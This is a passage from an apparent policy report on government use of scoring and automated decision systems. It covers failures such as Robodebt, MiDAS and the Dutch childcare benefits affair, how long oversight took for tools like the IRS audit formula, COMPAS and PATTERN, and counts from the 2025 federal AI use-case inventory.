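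A forecaster should ask how often officials made the recommended choice before they had the tool, or how often they make it now when they cannot see the score. An agency can measure the second rate cheaply by calculating scores for every case and hiding some of them from officials for a few months, as the US Board of Parole did. It should also report how often staff complete the score. In Virginia, staff completed it for only about 70 percent of defendants who appeared eligible, although some of the rest may not have qualified.

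**Changes in outcomes** can be judged only with a comparison group and a clear statement of the tool's goal. With Virginia's score, sentences followed risk more closely but no fewer people went to prison, so whether it succeeded depends on which of these was the goal. A forecaster who checks only whether decisions changed would miss this difference.

Detecting **fading** requires taking the same measure at several dates. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Yet in 2016, after the state had revised the tool, judges gave alternative sentences to 42 percent of the people it classed as low risk, almost the same share as in the early years. A steady follow rate can hide a decline in influence if judges are making the choices they would have made without the score. The 1970s parole trial and the first Pennsylvania comparison each lasted less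 than eight months, too short to detect a reversal like Kentucky's.

The tool's place in the process also matters. Bail and sentencing scores go to a judge who must consider the case anyway and can easily disregard the score. The IRS applies its formula earlier, so examiners seldom see a return that scored low. The override rate for such a tool covers only the cases it selected, so a forecaster needs a random sample of the others to learn what officials would have chosen.

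## Failures and the time it took to stop them

A judge who distrusts a risk score can ignore it, which limits the harm a bad score can do. Some agencies have instead let a computer decide cases, or have planned a whole operation around a system that did not work. Official records of four such failures since 2006 are detailed enough to date each step from launch to redress. Only the Dutch childcare case involved an actuarial method. The others involved a data-collection device and two benefit systems that accused people based on income records, largely by simple arithmetic.

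### Handheld computers for the 2010 census

In 2006 the US Census Bureau awarded Harris a $600 million contract for the Field Data Collection Automation programme, according to Government Technology's *E-Count*. Harris was to supply handheld computers with satellite positioning for 525,000 enumerators, who would use them to check the address list before the census and later to interview households that had not returned a form.

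In October 2007 the GAO warned publicly that three of the Census Bureau's four technology projects were late or over budget, and that the handhelds posed the biggest threat (Government Executive, *GAO cites cost, schedule risks in IT projects supporting census*, 2007). An independent assessment suggested that the bureau consider paper forms as a backup. On 5 March 2008 Powner and Scirè reported "significant problems" to a Senate committee on the GAO's behalf (*Information Technology*, 2008).

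In April 2008, Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez admitted to Congress that the Census Bureau's handheld computer project had serious schedule, performance and cost problems. He partly blamed poor communication with a main contractor, according to Route Fifty's *Census ditches handheld units for 2010 count* (2008). The bureau returned to paper for household interviews, its largest field operation, and kept the handhelds only for checking addresses. It had taken six months to act on the GAO's October 2007 warning.

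The bureau signed the contract before it knew exactly what it wanted. According to GAO, the bureau and Harris did not agree on performance requirements for the devices until September 2008, more than two years after the award. Estimates of the extra cost ranged from $600 million to $2 billion. The census was the most expensive in American history up to then, at $13 billion, but much of that had nothing to do with the handhelds.

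Stopping was also risky. The GAO testified to Congress in March 2009 that the bureau still lacked a detailed plan for developing and testing the paper operation (House Oversight Committee, 2012). Enumerators nevertheless finished the fieldwork roughly on schedule. The failure harmed no identifiable person, so there was nobody to compensate, and taxpayers bore the cost.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

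In 2011 auditors said that mistakes and fraud at Michigan's unemployment office had cost the state $260 million (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

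Many of the false findings came from averaging. The agency had a worker's wages for a whole quarter, but it paid benefits by the week. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for nine weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the last four weeks of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, her $9,000 becomes $692 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in every week she claimed. The agency later found that this averaging explained 72 percent of the fraud findings it had reversed up to May 2017. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice by then.

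Published error rates range from 44 to 93 percent because they cover different cases.

| Who checked | Cases checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State auditor, February 2016 | Fraud findings that people appealed | 92% |
| Agency, December 2016 | A first batch decided by computer | 93% |
| Agency, May 2017 | 14,454 cases, about half of a batch of 28,000 | 47.5% |
| Agency, completed review | 40,195 unappealed cases decided by computer | 85% |
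| Agency, completed review | 22,589 unappealed cases passed to an investigator | 44% |

The State of Michigan's completed review gives the best estimate of the computer's error rate because it does not rely on people who chose to appeal, who were more likely to be innocent. Its error rates for the computer and for investigators imply about 44,000 wrong findings among 62,784 cases, or 70 percent. Investigators cut the error rate roughly in half but were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

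When the state auditor criticised the agency in April 2016, a local television station had already been reporting for about a year on people who were wrongly accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so many could not appeal in time.

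The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, after 22 months. It published the 93 percent figure 16 months later. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) quotes Congressman Sander Levin, who said the fully automated system had broken federal law and called for a review of every case.

The agency began refunding money as it reversed findings, but compensation for the harm took longer. In 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and later that year the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. In December 2023 the agency was still waiting to replace its old computer system.

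### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia began a pilot of a very similar calculation in April 2015, four months before Michigan stopped deciding cases by computer. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 tax year. It compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with the yearly income in tax office records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the department spread the yearly income evenly across the year. The press called the scheme Robodebt.

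This example uses simplified benefit rules. A man earns $26,000 in the first six months of the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other six months. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. He can earn up to $100 a fortnight and still receive the full benefit, and each dollar he earns above that reduces it by 50 cents.

| | Each of the first 13 fortnights | Each of the last 13 fortnights |
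|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The calculation assigns half his income, $13,000, to months when he earned nothing. It produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although he owes nothing. To disprove the debt, he would have to find payslips that might be five years old.

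Averaging gives the right answer for a person with steady pay, but the department used it on people who were claiming unemployment benefits, usually because their pay had stopped. For someone who earned nothing while on benefits, the error can only increase the debt.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the launch, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced how officials put such concerns aside while they prepared the plan for cabinet. The public objected strongly by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The appeals tribunal struck down averaged debts in many cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government stopped basing debts on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

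According to *Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a royal commission, the government had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The prime minister's office later put the number of victims at more than 500,000. There is no error rate comparable with Michigan's, but every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, even if the person did owe something.

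The government announced refunds in 2020, and a class action settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not had, and they reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million will go to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total of the false debts.

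In September 2026 parliament passed a law so that the payments would not be taxed or reduce anyone's benefits. Meanwhile, the company that financed the class action had appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. Until October 2019, officials demanded the whole allowance back if a parent had failed to pay even a small part of their share. If childcare cost €10,000, the allowance was €8,000, and a mother paid €1,500 of the €2,000 she owed, she had to repay all €8,000. Under a proportionate rule, she would have had to repay hundreds of euros.

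From April 2013 the office also used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that low incomes raised an applicant's risk score and high incomes lowered it. Officials also treated dual nationality as a possible sign of risk, which the Dutch privacy regulator later called illegal and discriminatory.

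Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that parents, journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model or even about its existence.

In August 2013, officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not understand the rules, according to *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a later inquiry by the House of Representatives. The National Ombudsman took up the complaints in a 2017 report, but the inquiry found that officials had treated the case he examined as an isolated one.

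Dutch judges could have stopped the demands for full repayment earlier. According to Jaeger (2023), a tax law firm writing about a later ruling, administrative judges accepted full repayment until 23 October 2019. That day the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, began to require that repayment demands be proportionate. The tax office switched off the risk model in July 2020 after a report by the consultancy KPMG, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

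The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over its handling of the parents' data. It fined the office another €3.7 million over a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters that also listed people with no connection to childcare, according to DutchNews (2022). Both fines were tiny compared with the cost of redress.

About 69,500 parents have applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and paid an average of about €40,400 each after a full assessment, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of the €6.9 billion the whole operation had cost by then. The rest included further damages, debt relief and administration. The total budget is €11.3 billion.

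The redress has had failures of its own. Staff wrongly rejected 14,805 victims at a quick first check and recognised them only later. Judges set the redress office a deadline in 17,937 cases, and it missed the deadline in 14,083. The number of victims is in dispute. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) says that the newspaper NRC, drawing on seven people close to the assessments, reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back. If NRC is right, only about 24,000 of the recognised parents may be real victims, and mistaken payments have delayed help for them.

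The government aims to finish by the end of 2027, but in September 2026 the responsible minister said it would miss that date unless the work sped up. A foundation that handles claims for extra damages was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675.

On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague extended the state's liability to the children of one victim. The state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight years, and she lost her home twice (Van Arendonk 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The judges held that officials should have foreseen the effect on the children and taken it into account. They called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling, and they have not yet set the damages. On 3 December members of parliament asked the government about the ruling.

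### The four timelines side by side

| Step | Census handhelds | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2006 | October 2013 | April 2015 | Repayment rule from the mid-2000s; model from April 2013 |
| Early warning, and from whom | October 2007, GAO | About spring 2015, local television | Late 2014, government lawyers | August 2013, ministry officials |
| Official admission | April 2008 | December 2016 | November 2019 | January 2021, when the government resigned |
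| Stop | April 2008, for most uses | August 2015 | November 2019 | Rule, October 2019; model, July 2020 |
| Redress | None due | Refunds, then a settlement in 2022 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2026 | Payments under way, to finish in 2027 |
| Launch to stop | About 2 years | 1 year 10 months | 4 years 7 months | Model, 7 years 3 months |
| Early warning to stop | 6 months | A few months | Almost 5 years | Rule, 6 years 2 months |

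Redress took longer in Michigan and Australia than the schemes themselves had lasted. Michigan settled about seven years after it stopped its scheme, and Australia's second settlement came almost seven years after income averaging ended. If the Dutch government meets its target, it will complete redress eight years after the court changed the repayment rule, which officials had applied for well over a decade.

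The failure of the handhelds hurt the Census Bureau, which had bought them. If the bureau had ignored the GAO, it would have had no working way to interview households in 2010, and everyone would have known by the summer. A benefits office doesn't face the same disruption when it accuses the wrong person. If that person pays a false debt, the payment looks the same in the accounts as payment of a real one. All three offices were also under political pressure to catch fraud or recover money, and they left it to claimants to prove their innocence.

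Robodebt adds to the earlier finding that agencies adopt methods faster when errors show quickly. The people who received the letters saw the errors quickly but had no power to stop the scheme.

Michigan is the exception, since its agency stopped within months of the first news reports. The agency depended on federal rules and a federal department that had rejected averaging, whereas in Australia the national government ran the scheme itself. Michigan's experience did not help Australia, which used averaging for more than four years after Michigan stopped.

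### Method, purchasing, law and human review

These failures had different causes, and a forecaster who blames all of them on algorithms will expect the wrong remedy to work.

| | Method | Purchasing | Law | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census handhelds | Unreliable devices | Main cause | Sound | Worked, through auditors |
| MiDAS | Main cause | Not shown | Averaging disallowed | Missing in most cases, weak in the rest |
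| Robodebt | Main cause | Not shown | No authority for averaged debts | Left mostly to claimants |
| Dutch benefits | Biased selection | Not shown | Main cause | Present, but applied the harsh rule |

In the Dutch case, the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage, while the model helped to decide who suffered it. If the office had chosen parents at random, the mother in the example would still have owed €8,000 once she was selected. If the law had been proportionate, a biased model would still have sent more poor families for checking, which is wrong in itself, but few of them would have lost their homes.

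Other risk models in the same tax administration worked well. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) examined a fairly simple model for checking VAT refunds. The model raised the share of checked returns that contained errors from 17 to 34 percent. A business with a mistake in its VAT return had to correct it, so a business selected wrongly faced little more than an inspection.

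A fairer penalty would have made Robodebt's false debts smaller, but they would still have been false. Human checking would have helped only if staff had asked employers for fortnightly pay records, which was the costly work that averaging was meant to avoid. Michigan's 44 percent error rate shows that investigators add little when they start from an accusation generated by a computer. In the Dutch case, caseworkers and judges were involved at every stage, but for years they enforced the same rule.

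### Failures that nobody exposed

All four cases are on the list because somebody exposed them, so they cannot show how often government systems fail. They probably also make failures look shorter than they are, because a faulty system that has run unnoticed for fifteen years has no stop date and is missing from the table. The adoption lags have a similar gap, since they leave out methods that no agency ever adopted.

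The known dates of the warnings depend on how hard investigators searched. The Australian royal commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), so it could find legal advice written before the launch. Michigan had audits and lawsuits but no inquiry on that scale, and its earliest known warning comes from television. Some of Michigan's staff may well have objected in 2013. If so, the agency took two years to act, not a few months.

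These failures were also easier to expose than those of most scoring tools would be. Someone billed for money he does not owe knows something is wrong and can check the bill against his payslips, but a family that a housing agency ranks too low may never learn that it had a score.

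## How long oversight took to arrive

A taxpayer who receives an audit letter cannot tell whether the IRS audits people like her more often than others, because finding out requires access to many cases. Legislators, judges, official auditors and outside researchers have examined governments' statistical methods, some within two years of first use and others after half a century. They usually checked first whether officials followed set rules, gave reasons and allowed appeals. Most checks on whether a method treated one group worse than another came decades later.

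### Two official reviews of the tax formula

In 1976, seven years after the IRS began using its formula, DIF, GAO published a review that Congress's joint tax committee had requested. The main question was whether IRS procedures generally protected taxpayers against abuse, and GAO testified that December that they did. In most cases, the person who chose a return did not audit it, so an examiner had little opportunity to target a particular taxpayer.

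One large exception was the 10 percent of returns audited by district offices that examiners had personally picked. Examiners did not have to write down why they picked them. GAO asked for written explanations, but the IRS agreed only to review the matter. GAO also wanted the IRS to measure how much the staff who screened high-scoring returns changed the results, but the IRS showed little willingness.

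GAO also surveyed taxpayers in four districts and found that a quarter of those told they owed more had not heard about their right to appeal. It found one kind of unequal treatment as well. Audit staff were not always stationed where compliance was worst, so some people faced an audit merely because of where they lived. The testimony compared regions and income classes, but not races. In the same period ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that the IRS publish its audit results every year by income level.

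At the request of the House tax committee, GAO returned to the subject in *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999), which covers 1.07 million face-to-face audits of returns received from 1992 to 1994. Of these, 59 percent were selected using DIF. Audits from other sources, such as referrals from state tax agencies, were generally less often fruitless and led to larger tax bills. But the IRS collected an estimated 57 percent of the extra tax it recommended in DIF audits and 35 percent in the others. At those rates, an audit from another source had to recommend about 1.6 times as much tax to bring in as much money. GAO again broke down the results by income and type of taxpayer, but not by race.

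### Keeping the formula secret

The first law written specifically about the selection formula allowed the IRS to keep it secret. Susan and Philip Long, who studied the IRS, had used the Freedom of Information Act to seek data from the random audits, and in 1979 a federal appeals court largely sided with them. In 1981 Congress amended the tax code so that the IRS no longer has to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury decides that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

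The IRS has a sound reason for secrecy, since a taxpayer who knew the weights could adjust a return to stay below the cut-off. But secrecy means that outsiders can test the system only with the agency's help. The 1981 law restricts the public, not the IRS, so it does not count as oversight.

In 1998, 29 years after DIF's first use, Congress required the IRS to explain to taxpayers how it selects returns. The explanation is general and does not reveal the formula. The same law required the IRS to evaluate employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly and equitably, which gave later critics a standard to hold the agency to.

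### Inferring race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated it in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, first released in January 2023. The team, which included an IRS employee and a Treasury economist, analysed about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits.

The method starts with the share of Americans who are Black and updates it with three facts about each taxpayer:

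odds of being Black = odds in the population × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is how common a name or neighbourhood is among Black people divided by how common it is among everyone else. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, his surname three times and his neighbourhood four times. About 12.2 percent of the population is Black, so the starting odds are 0.139. Multiplying them by 2, 3 and 4 gives odds of 3.3, or a probability of 77 percent. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably false, but the estimates held up well against records of actual race.

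The researchers examining the tax agency took their first-name data from mortgage applications, because lenders have to record applicants' race so that regulators can oversee lending.

The researchers then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer above as 77 percent of a Black taxpayer and 23 percent of a non-Black one, which blurs the groups together and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, then takes the difference between the line's values at zero and one. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with higher probabilities also face more audits, perhaps because they are poorer. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list race, and found that both estimates erred in the expected directions. The true gap should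 therefore lie between them.

By the low estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, making the rate for Black taxpayers 2.9 times as high. By the high estimate, it was 4.7 times as high. The results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

### Why credit audits drove the gap

Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. In the study's main calculation, this difference among claimants accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap, but other reasonable methods give figures from 32 to 83 percent.

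The IRS selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns with the Dependent Database, introduced in 2001, rather than with DIF. The database checks returns against records such as birth certificates and custody orders, assigns risk scores, and selects cases without a person reviewing them. It is meant to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to.

To test whether that purpose mattered, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing the same number of claimants. They used about 72,000 random audits from the National Research Program, which gave the true amount owed on every return.

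| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target is all unpaid tax. Among claimants, the largest underpayments come from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a person may claim produce large overclaims of credits and are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Lower marriage rates probably contribute, because someone who lives with a partner's child often cannot claim the child unless the couple is married.

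The IRS had a practical reason for its choice, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Switching targets would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. In the simulations based on predictions, it would also raise the underpayment found per audit from $5,952 to $10,164, which is far more than the added cost. The obstacle is staff, because business audits need more hours and better-trained examiners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS said that limited resources had forced it towards simple audits by post.

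Reports of improper EITC payments had also led Treasury inspectors, GAO and Congress to press the IRS for more audits of claimants, according to an advisory subcommittee of the Treasury Department (2024). In 1997, Congress and the Clinton administration had agreed to protect the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Officials checked closely for wrongful payments for about 25 years before anyone measured who bore the burden of the checks.

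There were earlier signs. In 2021 TIGTA found unusually many EITC audits in five southern states. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) attributed at least half of the spike in audit rates among low-income taxpayers to projects on EITC eligibility.

### The IRS response up to 2026

IRS commissioner Danny Werfel acknowledged the disparity in May 2023, four months after the study came out. He told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency did not and would not consider race in selecting cases. That was true but did not answer the finding, because the gap arose without anyone using race. In September the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings.

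The IRS division responsible then cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53 percent, from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Halving the audits roughly halves the percentage-point gap in audit rates, even if the IRS still selects Black claimants at three times the rate of others. To change how it selects claimants, the IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned tests of two machine-learning models, one aimed at business expenses. But TIGTA found no goals for how far the disparity should fall.

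GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) identified further problems in the Dependent Database. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS also counted an audit as successful when the taxpayer did not reply, and its own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Planners who rely on past results could therefore keep choosing people who do not answer letters instead of people who owe money. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. GAO still listed them as open in July 2026, although the IRS's latest updates were from January 2025.

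Pressure in the other direction has returned. The share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). The IRS has also lost nearly a third of its audit staff (Money, 2026), which makes cheap audits by post more attractive. In September, Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that middle-income earners were still the least likely to be audited.

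### Parole, sentencing and PATTERN

Oversight of the federal parole score came almost at once. The parole board began testing its guidelines, which included the Salient Factor Score, in one region in 1972 and used them nationally by 1974. In October 1974, a federal appeals court ruled in *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* that the board should have published them as a proposed rule and invited comments.

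Congress followed with the Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976, which required the parole authority to have guidelines and to notify prisoners of decisions in writing within 21 days. Officials had to give specific reasons for refusing parole, and they could depart from the guidelines only for good cause, which they had to explain. Prisoners could now challenge a miscounted conviction or a weak reason for departing from the guidelines. The law did not require anyone to compare results by race.

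Eaglin (2019), in *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, argues that such tools make racial inequality in punishment look natural, because people debate the tool's accuracy instead of the inequality. The federal case fits her argument, since the first rules dealt with notice and reasons. But a score also leaves a record that outsiders can analyse. In May 2016 ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The company replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The journalists could make this comparison because the county's records listed race.

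The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the same tool two months later. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest a score whose weights the company kept secret.

In *State v. Loomis* the court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for their sentences. Each report containing a score must include a warning that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. These limits are weak because a judge who reads that a score may be biased still can't tell how far to adjust it, and the court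 did not order the state to test the tool by race. The ruling came four years after Wisconsin began using the tool statewide in 2012.

Congress required more oversight of PATTERN, the federal prison tool. Months before Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018, the Congressional Research Service had described the criticism that risk tools could discriminate because some risk factors are correlated with race. The act ordered the Justice Department to review the tool every year and compare reoffending rates across groups of prisoners in the same risk category. It also ordered regular audits by GAO.

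The review published in December 2021 found that the general version of PATTERN overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. Scoring errors had also put about 14,000 people in the wrong category. The department corrected the scoring and changed the cut-offs in 2022. In March 2023 GAO reported that the Bureau of Prisons lacked the data to show whether it had assessed prisoners on time.

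### Matching records between agencies

Computer matching compares two agencies' files to find people who appear in both when they should not. In 1977 the federal welfare department began checking welfare rolls against the government's payroll. The president's budget office issued guidelines in 1979, but Congress did not set binding rules until the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, eleven years after matching began.

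Under the act, agencies must sign a written agreement, publish a notice and get approval from an internal board before they match records. They must also verify a match independently and give the person a chance to contest it before they cut any benefits. For income, they must confirm the amount, whether the person could use it, and when the person had it. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income without checking when they had it.

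The act covers procedure only. It also exempts matching for tax administration, so it gave EITC claimants no protection against errors in the records behind the Dependent Database.

### The lags compared

The table counts years from first routine use. Private scorecards are included because the 1974 credit law was aimed at private lenders.

| Method and first routine use | First known check | Who acted | Lag in years |
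|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | | | |
| Federal parole score, 1974 | *Pickus*, 1974 (law in 1976) | Court, then Congress | 0 (2 for the law) |
| FHA mortgage scorecard, 2004 | GAO report, 2006 | Official auditor | 2 |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin, 2012 | *Loomis*, 2016 | Court | 4 |
| Tax audit formula, 1969 | GAO report, 1976 | Official auditor | 7 |
| Computer matching, 1977 | Matching Act, 1988 | Congress | 11 |
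| Private credit scorecards, 1958 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 1974 | Congress | 16 |
| Census sampling, 1940 | Census law, 1957 | Congress | 17 |
| Illinois parole tables, 1933 | None known before parole release ended | Nobody | Over 40 |
| **Outcomes by race** | | | |
| PATTERN, January 2020 | Justice Department review, December 2021 | Reviewers, by order of Congress | 2 |
| Dependent Database, 2001 | Elzayn and colleagues, 2023 | Outside researchers | 22 |
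| Private credit scorecards, 1958 | Federal Reserve report, 2007 | Regulator, by order of Congress | 49 |
| Tax audit formula, 1969 | Elzayn and colleagues, 2023 | Outside researchers | 54 |

The median lag for procedure is seven years without Illinois and nine with it. Courts and auditors were faster than Congress, partly because a court needs only one person with a grievance and an auditor needs only a request, while Congress has to pass a law.

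Four outcome checks are too few for a useful average, but they suggest what caused the delay. The tax agency did not collect data on race, and lenders mostly could not collect it, so researchers had to infer race or match records from another agency. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes the same difficulty with the mortgage interest deduction, where disparities had been hard to quantify for lack of data on claims by race. The Bureau of Prisons already recorded race, and Congress had ordered the comparison in advance, so reviewers took about two years. This is the only such case in the table, so it is unclear which condition mattered more.

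### Whether oversight always trails

The record mostly supports the common view that oversight trails technology, but credit scoring is a partial exception. The 1974 act came 16 years after the first commercial scorecards, but 15 years before the general-purpose FICO score and 21 years before Freddie Mac asked mortgage lenders for scores. The law was late for the first users, but it was in force before most of the scoring it now governs began.

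Congress managed this because it was regulating the decision to lend, whatever method a lender used. Women's complaints about being refused credit had prompted the law, which covered scorecards as well as loan officers. A forecaster who counts only from the arrival of a new tool can miss older laws that already apply to it. PATTERN is a stronger exception, because Congress ordered the tool and its audits in the same act.

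However, lending outcomes were measured long after the law addressed them. Congress banned racial discrimination in lending in 1976, but the Federal Reserve's national comparison of credit scores by race came 31 years later, after Congress ordered it in 2003.

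## Where AI in government stands in 2026

A presidential order of December 2020 told US civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress required the lists by law in December 2022, weeks after the public release of ChatGPT. Anyone can now download the combined list, but its entries vary widely. One may be a chatbot for drafting letters, another a model that sorts tips for investigators, and a third a project that nobody has built yet.

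### A chatbot, a ranking model and an agent

Forecasters should distinguish three kinds of adoption. In the simplest, an employee uses a chatbot for her own work, such as summarising a long report or drafting a letter, and decides what to keep. The State Department has its own chatbot for this, StateChat.

Some FBI field offices use machine learning to triage threats, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The model sorts cases, and an official decides what to do with them. Burgess's parole table and the IRS audit formula also sorted cases for officials, using simpler arithmetic.

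An agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself. It could read a benefits claim, write to the applicant for a missing payslip and approve the payment without an official looking at the file. Published examples of agents acting on a person's case are hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a security tool with "Automated Enforcement" in its title, but that tool monitors computer networks. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, South Korea's science ministry has set up a team to develop agents, but this is a plan and not yet a use.

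A chatbot leaves decisions to the official, as the punched-card machine did. A ranking model produces advice for her or narrows the set of cases she sees. An agent makes decisions in her place, and its nearest precedents are the Michigan and Australian systems that automatically generated accusations against people.

### What the federal inventories count

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, collects agencies' lists of AI uses once a year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report each use from the time they start to develop or buy it through the year after they retire it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part. Most basic and applied research is also exempt.

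The 2023 total below comes from Brookings, the 2024 figures from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, and the 2025 figures from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

| Inventory | Uses reported | Agencies listing uses | Uses in the higher-risk category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | No comparable figure | – |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 | 16.5% |
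| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 445 | 12.3% |

Government Executive counts 56 agencies for 2025, while Brookings counts 41. Some of the other 15 may have filed a return without listing any individual AI use.

Most of these uses are not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* breaks down the 2025 total by stage, using OMB's file.

| Stage | Uses | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
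| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Only 29 percent of the listed uses were in operation, or 35 percent excluding retired uses and those with no stage. The definition used for the older methods excludes trials, so the comparable figure for first routine use is about 1,040, not 3,611. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) puts the number deployed or in pilots at more than 1,800, compared with 1,480 in the table. It probably includes the 338 uses with no stage, which would bring the table's total to 1,818.

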